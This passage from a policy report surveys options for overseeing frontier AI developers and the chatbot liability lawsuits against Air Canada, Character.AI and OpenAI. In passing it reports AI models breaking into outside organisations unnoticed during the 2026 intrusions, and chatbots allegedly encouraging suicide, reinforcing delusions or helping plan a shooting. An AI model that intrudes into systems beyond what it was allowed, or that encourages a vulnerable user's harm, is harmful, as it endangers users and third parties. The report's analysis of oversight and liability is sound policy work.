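Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm as "restricted" to warn investors. In the first year after it gained this power, it labelled no firms, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG, which advises securities litigation firms, had only public information, so FINRA may have had reasons that outsiders could not see. FINRA does bar individual brokers every year, but Kahn reports that whistleblowers accuse it of going easy on those at the biggest firms. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee almost only big firms, and a handful of them would supply most of its budget.

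Policy experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make a related criticism in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank. They compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to limit this conflict by giving public members a majority on its board. But public members can develop conflicts of interest too, and these can shift the board's priorities.

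One proposal would split AI safety testing into three parts with separate finances. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest organisations would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, could do them together with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Companies would sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to internal models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

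This addresses the conflict of interest better than a board majority would, because a company could not cut off an evaluator after a harsh report. But Nguyen and colleagues do not identify who would supply the outside money, and a company could still refuse to sign. They doubt that the public would trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments.

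In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) similarly uses the example of finance to argue that a self-regulatory body can do a narrow job under public oversight but cannot replace that oversight.

### Government testers and their powers

Governments already run bodies that test or oversee frontier AI, funded by taxes rather than industry fees. Most of these bodies still depend on companies' consent.

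| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Can it compel access? | What can it order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre | The administration | No, it tests models by agreement | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force, a US task force | The president | No such power announced | Nothing announced |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | No, it tests models by agreement | Nothing |
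| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Through the Commission: fixes, restrictions, withdrawal and fines |

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, have the AI Office or outside experts test the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But these rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

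In return for access to models, CAISI and the British institute can offer expertise that draws on secret government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Developers need that knowledge to decide what to test for. But a company can still refuse access, or share a model too late for thorough tests.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the White House accord in which AI companies promised to hire outside auditors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). The force coordinates federal policy and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The Federal Trade Commission can subpoena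 companies, but that power comes from its own consumer-protection law. Trump had also talked about a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord gave such a committee no legal authority over the companies.

### How a voluntary system came to block releases

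On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on early government access to AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licence requirement.

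Ten days later the administration used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most powerful models. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI then had to wait for government approval of GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of American firms at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order called for but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

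Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not create a licensing system without a new law or an existing power. The administration used export controls instead. After Anthropic's experience, other developers had good reason to agree to requests that were formally voluntary.

Critics on the left and right feared political abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue could extract concessions, including over its models' output. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the withdrawal continued a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its model Claude. The later restrictions on OpenAI suggest that the feud was not the only reason. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether officials treated the two companies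 alike, and neither company could know in advance what it had to do.

### Federal examiners and the Senate draft

OpenAI's plan, published on 2 June, would require a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could test three models at a time and five arrived together, two might be released untested. Because there are only about five leading developers, Khan thinks government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private testing industry.

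A draft by the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).

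The draft would also override state AI laws. Negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the last weeks of this Congress, after the November election.

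Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised preemption in the June House draft, has published a more detailed design in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Federal examiners would test models, inspect companies' safety practices and judge whether their frameworks were adequate. A permanent team would monitor each developer, as Federal Reserve teams do with the largest banks. In an emergency, named senior officials could immediately halt a model, including one in internal use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company might wait about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

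Bank supervision also shows the limits of this approach. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. ARI would leave less room for such delay by requiring each framework to specify in advance when the company must stop. If the company and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the company would stop until they settled the matter.

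### An auditor of auditors

A government that lacks the staff to examine AI companies could instead check the private auditors who do. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC appoints its five members. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so it does not have to please the audit firms it inspects. Each year its inspectors review a sample of the largest firms' audits. The board can demand a firm's working papers, fine the firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

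Inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better, and a poor audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, two decades of inspections have not ended careless auditing. AI auditors would be harder to inspect than financial auditors without detailed standards like those accountants have.

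Staff at the accounting firm KPMG tried to evade PCAOB inspections by obtaining confidential lists of the audits to be inspected. Former and current PCAOB employees helped them, including some who had moved to KPMG or wanted to. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. An AI oversight board would recruit from the same small group of specialists as AI auditors and developers, so it would need strict rules on staff moving to or from those employers.

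A PCAOB for AI would let each developer choose its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes a clearinghouse in which a federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. This resembles the system that worked in Gujarat, except that paying the fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, unless customers or a law gave it a reason to join.

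ARI suggests a compromise for when enough good verifiers exist. For each type of risk, such as cyberattacks, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. If the developer's verifier found the safeguards sound but the government's found a serious gap, the regulator would know what to investigate. The government would still do some examinations itself so that its staff kept the skill.

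### Accident investigators and public inquiries

Regular audits are a poor way to find out why a particular accident happened. After the intrusions of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents, since voluntary reports had not been enough. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how such a power can work. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and taxpayers fund the board. It can subpoena records and witnesses and take control of wreckage, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It publishes findings and recommends changes, which regulators may reject.

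An AI version of the NTSB could have demanded all the relevant logs from OpenAI and told the company to keep the main model available for questioning. METR had to work with the logs that OpenAI collected. But such an agency would first need to hear about accidents, which is why Arnold's two requests belong together. Unlike plane crashes, AI accidents can go unnoticed, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

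The NTSB relies on manufacturers for technical help, as an AI investigator would have to rely on AI companies. In 2024 Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of the inquiry into a door panel that had blown out of a 737 Max in flight. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and continued the inquiry. METR, which wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders, could not have done anything similar to OpenAI.

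US law forbids the use of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in lawsuits for damages, to encourage people to give frank evidence. This puts victims at a disadvantage, though they can still use investigators' factual findings. An AI investigator would need a similar distinction between its reports and its factual findings, because people who sue a developer often cannot discover the facts on their own.

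A public inquiry is a one-off alternative that can also examine managers and ministers. In 2020 the British government set up an inquiry into Horizon, faulty accounting software that had led to hundreds of people who ran post offices being wrongly convicted. The inquiry could not compel evidence until 2021, when the government gave it that power after victims and politicians objected. It then questioned executives, engineers and officials in public. By then the software was more than 20 years old, so an inquiry of this kind can establish responsibility but comes too late to prevent much of the harm. The congressional investigation that Public Citizen requested into the Hugging Face case would be a quicker American equivalent, since committees of Congress can also issue subpoenas.

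### Pay, secrecy and political control

Any of these bodies would compete for staff with companies that pay far more than governments. The PCAOB's separate funding has helped it compete. In 2024 its chair earned more than $600,000, roughly three times as much as the SEC's chair. ARI suggests hiring examiners through a national laboratory, which can offer better pay than an ordinary government department. Nguyen and colleagues propose funding students who promise to work in evaluation afterwards, and limiting moves to AI companies. Such limits might put off some of the best candidates, but the KPMG case suggests that going without them is risky.

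Evaluators of frontier models also produce secrets that FINRA never handles. A report that explains how a model helped design a weapon could itself be dangerous, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for cleared officials. They want these categories settled at the start because officials tend to classify more and more without a limit. Confidentiality also has a drawback at the PCAOB, which keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix them, but clients who chose the firm in the meantime never learn about them.

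Political control may be the hardest obstacle in the United States. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. A board at arm's length from the White House is also vulnerable to political control. New SEC leaders pushed out the PCAOB's chair in 2021 and again in 2025, both times after the presidency changed parties.

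The Federation of American Scientists expects such pressure to grow because recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One ruling, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The federation concludes that private auditors should do the evaluations under federal oversight. But a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them.

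ARI would write more of the protection into law. Regulators could add types of risk but not drop any that Congress had listed, and they could never lower the required margin of safety. A court would have to approve any emergency order that lasted beyond the short initial period. A hostile administration could still neglect enforcement or leave posts empty, but would find it harder to change the standards for a favoured company or keep a rival's model off the market.

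## Lawsuits against companies that make or deploy chatbots

Audits and regulators aim to prevent harm, but they don't compensate people whom a chatbot has already harmed. Those people can sue under laws much older than chatbots. One passenger successfully sued Air Canada under such laws over a faulty chatbot on its website. Suits against the companies that build chatbots are much harder to win, especially when they concern a death.

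### How a passenger beat Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

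The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. Moffatt had to prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because Moffatt was its customer.
- The chatbot's answer was wrong or misleading. An Air Canada employee had already admitted this in an email.
- The airline had been careless. The tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
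- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another.
- Relying on it cost Moffatt money. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

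The case was simple because a screenshot showed what the chatbot had written and the ticket prices proved the loss. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the software or how it worked. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, by the law firm Lerners, and Moffatt needed no lawyer. The customer in the earlier example, whose bank's chatbot gave her wrong advice about a transfer, could bring much the same claim.

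A company with records of careful testing might defend itself against a negligence claim better than Air Canada did, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision also does not bind other courts. *A Word of Caution*, from the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

### What Megan Garcia had to show

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that its design had led to his death.

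The companies asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims continue. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would be enough to win, so the judge did not decide whether the app caused the death.

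| What Garcia had to show | What she alleged | The ruling of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care, for negligence | The company released an app that it knew was risky | Enough to continue |
| A product, for product liability | The app has many features of a product | A product, where the claim concerns the app's design |
| Carelessness or a defect | No age checks, no way to report problems, chatbots that pose as people | Left for later |
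| Causation | The app led to her son's death, and with a warning she would have kept him off it | Enough on the warning, otherwise left for later |
| Damage | Her son's death | Left for later |

Under Florida law, people generally have no duty to prevent a suicide unless they have taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia could not cite any legal authority for extending that duty to an app. The judge relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take care to reduce it.

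Whether the app was a product mattered because, under strict product liability, Garcia would not have to prove carelessness. Character Technologies called the app a service. American courts have also refused to treat ideas as products, for instance when families blamed violence on a video game. The judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in it and allowed claims about the design. This distinction is hard to make for a chatbot. Garcia counted human mannerisms, such as stuttering to seem nervous, as a design choice, but they appear only in the chatbot's words. In Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, defence lawyers still describe the product question as open.

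Google also had to stay in the case. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had studied the dangers of an earlier model behind Character.AI, and that Google later supplied computing services tailored to the start-up's needs. If true, this could make Google liable for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. Law professor Eric Goldman objects on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that a judge at this stage could not consider what Google had done to fix the problems in the meantime.

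### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

Character Technologies' most sweeping defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The company argued that every claim should fail because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's lawyers cited cases in which courts had dismissed claims against media companies even when their content had allegedly led a minor to suicide.

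The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Speech has to express something, and the company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters without explaining what made words assembled by a language model expressive. The judge drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove from a website.

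The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The concern is serious because people use chatbots to learn about politics, religion and much else, and a government could more easily censor the answers if they did not legally count as speech. But even if a higher court protected the answers, claims about missing age checks could survive because they do not depend on what a chatbot wrote.

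No higher court decided the question in this case. A company cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, and in July 2025 the judge denied permission for an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The parties settled in January 2026.

### The cases against OpenAI

By then, most of the new lawsuits were against OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege, among other things, that it failed to end dangerous conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use.

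In February 2026 a California court put twelve cases against OpenAI under joint management, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026) covers suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health. Joint management saves the courts and lawyers from repeating work but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

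More families have sued since. One mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). In October the law group Tech Justice Law (2026) helped file a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two suits on behalf of adults who say the chatbot drove them into psychosis. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

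Other suits concern killings by chatbot users. In August 2025 a former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. His estate alleges in federal court that ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing separately in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling did not settle whether OpenAI was at fault.

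### Nine states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the suits cite the Hugging Face intrusion.

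Florida had been the first state to sue, in June. It wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel.

A state suing over deceptive marketing avoids some of the problems a grieving family faces. It generally has to show that the company's statements were misleading, not that the chatbot caused a particular death. States also have investigators and can afford years of litigation. But penalties usually go to the state, so a victory might change how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT without compensating the Raines.

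### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

A family that sues over a suicide must show that the death would probably not have happened without the company's wrongdoing, and that the harm was foreseeable. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts have traditionally treated it as a voluntary act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death, with some exceptions.

Garcia's own complaint shows how a company might contest causation. A therapist who did not know about the app had diagnosed her son with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. A defendant could argue that these problems came first. Garcia could answer that the app had caused or worsened them, but experts would have to work out how her son would have fared without it, and they could no longer interview him. The lawyers in the Habib case emphasise that he had no history of mental illness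 and that police found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, a jury would have fewer other explanations to consider.

Causation may be easier to prove in the epilepsy case. Doctors can testify about what happens when a patient reduces anti-seizure medication, and the court can compare the chatbot's schedule with standard medical advice. The parents would still have to show that their daughter followed the chatbot's schedule.

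When a chatbot user kills someone else, the parties argue over whether the company could have foreseen it. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also claims free speech protection, which the widow disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her case may depend heavily on what the gunman typed and what OpenAI's systems detected.

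### Section 230 and access to chat logs

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for material that other people provide. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. This defence is weaker for chatbots because the company's own model writes the answers. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument than OpenAI, since its users can create characters by describing them. But Garcia alleged that even these characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

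Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The Garcia ruling is weak evidence of this, because the defendants argued mainly about free speech and whether the chatbot was a product. Social media cases offer some guidance. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases about harm to young users to trial. Like the plaintiffs in those cases, people suing AI companies focus on design, such as a chatbot's human manner or its long-term memory. Companies also risk weakening their Section 230 defence, because the more they present a chatbot's answers as their own protected expression, the harder it is to attribute those answers to somebody else.

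Families who sue also need the conversations. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a parent may have to reconstruct months of chats from an account they cannot open. The company has the full record, and courts can order it to hand that over. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That case was an emergency, and other plaintiffs may wait much longer. New European rules also try to give plaintiffs better access to evidence.

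Chat logs can help either side. They might show that a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user, or that it repeatedly urged him to call a helpline. They are also extremely private. In written testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

### Settlements without precedents

Garcia's settlement spared her a trial over her son's death and the risk of losing. But the terms are confidential, so other families cannot tell what such a claim is worth, and insurers cannot use the amount to price the risk. The public also never saw the evidence a trial would have produced.

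Other courts can cite the May 2025 ruling but do not have to follow it. If companies settle their weakest cases and fight their strongest, the first binding decisions could favour them even if many other claims were sound. Bills in Congress and the states could resolve some of the open questions before the courts do.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. In filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*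 (2026).

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. People with claims must submit them in the bankruptcy case, where secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid first. Suppose $10 million is left after those payments, and the remaining creditors, including injured users, are owed $100 million. Each would get 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a valid $5 million claim would receive $500,000.

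Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy to find a buyer, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). That is a small sum for a company that may be liable for several deaths. Two years earlier, Google had made a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' technology and rehired the company's founders.

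A buyer in such a sale can usually take over the business free of old claims, so the app could keep operating while injured users shared what was left of the sale price. Those users could still sue other defendants, which makes the ruling that kept Google in the Garcia case more valuable, because Google can afford to pay damages.

A sale could also include users' private conversations. On 14 October a coalition of attorneys general notified the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with child safety and privacy; they did not object to a sale then, but reserved the right to do so (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Deleting the chats would protect users' privacy but could destroy records that families need as evidence.

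### Whom mock jurors blame

If one of these cases reaches a jury, the jurors may have to divide the fault by percentage. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short scenarios, none of which involved a suicide. In one scenario, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it.

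Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a comprehension check in both scenarios, 36% assigned some fault to the AI at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Three participants who had given identical first answers about the manuscript went different ways:

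| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. B spread it roughly in proportion to the other shares, while C cut the company's share and blamed the victim and user more. In many states, a victim's compensation falls by their share of the fault. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would receive $90,000 under A's answer and $75,000 under C's.

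In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received some of the blame that could have gone to the company. Much of this was proportional, as with B. But in 27% of the answers for which the researchers could calculate a proportional split, the company received less than its proportional share. Every participant got the same instruction between the two rounds, so some may simply have reconsidered their answers.

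In a third round, the researchers told participants how their percentages would affect compensation. Some learned about rules with sharp thresholds, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers under such rules changed enough to cross a threshold, as did 3 of 131 under rules without thresholds. Participants whose answers crossed a threshold and who gave a reason usually cited the facts of the case, not the money.

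These participants each read a paragraph alone, without hearing witnesses and lawyers or deliberating with others as real jurors do. In the scenarios, the victim and the user were also different people. In the Garcia and Raine cases, the user was also the victim, so any blame that jurors shifted from the AI to either role could reduce the family's compensation.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full award from any defendant who is partly at fault. If a jury found both Character Technologies and Google liable for a death, the family could collect the full award from Google. The rule would not restore money that victims lose when jurors blame them. In 23 of the 97 answers, jurors shifted blame to the victim but not to the user.

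## American bills on liability for AI harms

The chatbot cases have not settled whether an AI system is a product, how careful its developer must be or how companies should share the blame. Legislators could answer these questions by statute, but the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that this would work better than new rules.

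Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to deal with AI agents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody "liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If an agent breaks into a computer, the victim has to sue a company, which may owe nothing if it neither intended the break-in nor acted carelessly.

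### Four ways to sue a developer

The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Under the bill, Character Technologies could no longer argue, as it did in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, that its app was a service. The bill covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, from a frontier model to a bank's credit-scoring formula, and sets no threshold for computing power or revenue.

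It also defines harm broadly, to include financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. A bank customer who lost money because a chatbot misinformed her could therefore sue, whereas ordinary product liability would do little for her. She could win against the developer by proving any one of these, and that it caused her loss:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- The developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
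- The developer made a specific promise about the system that turned out to be false.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even when people misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last of these is strict liability, because the developer would owe damages even if it had taken all possible care.

To prove careless design, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The Raines, for example, might argue that ChatGPT could have ended conversations about suicide. Claimants would not have to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind usually result from defects. This would help claimants who cannot see how a company trained its model. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of the design,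 so a developer could not easily excuse a model's surprising behaviour.

The bill does not specify whether a claimant relying on strict liability must also show a safer alternative. If courts required this, the strict liability claim would add much less to the negligence claim than it seems to.

The bill would not require developers to warn users about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. A system that violated a safety law would be considered defective with respect to the risk that law addresses. Complying with the law would count in the developer's favour, but the bill has no safe harbour that would protect the developer from a lawsuit.

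The rules on defects concern the system "at the time of sale or distribution", which makes sense for a chatbot but not for a model that the company never sold. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model in internal use, so OpenAI could argue that these rules did not apply.

### When the deployer answers instead

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A modification counts only if it changes the system's purpose or function in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

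If the bank had loaded last year's terms into its chatbot, neither rule would apply. Developers expect clients such as the bank to add documents, and the bank's mistake would not be intentional misuse. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the customer could still bring a state-law claim against the bank for carelessness, like the one Jake Moffatt brought against Air Canada.

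If the developer were insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the bank would also owe whatever the developer would have owed. Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows that a developer could end up in this position. The bank could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer were solvent and in court, the judge would have to dismiss the bank from the case unless the bank had itself done something wrong under the Act.

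This arrangement protects victims well, but it could ruin a small deployer that chose its supplier in good faith, because the deployer's claim against a bankrupt developer might be almost worthless. The definition of a deployer includes someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, so courts would have to decide how far the duty to stand in for a bankrupt developer extends.

If the developer and the deployer were both at fault, each could be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused. The wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally covers the whole award. If the developer had no money and a court limited the deployer's liability to its own portion, the victim could lose much of the award.

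Contract clauses that release developers from their obligations would be unenforceable under the bill. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start before they turned 18.

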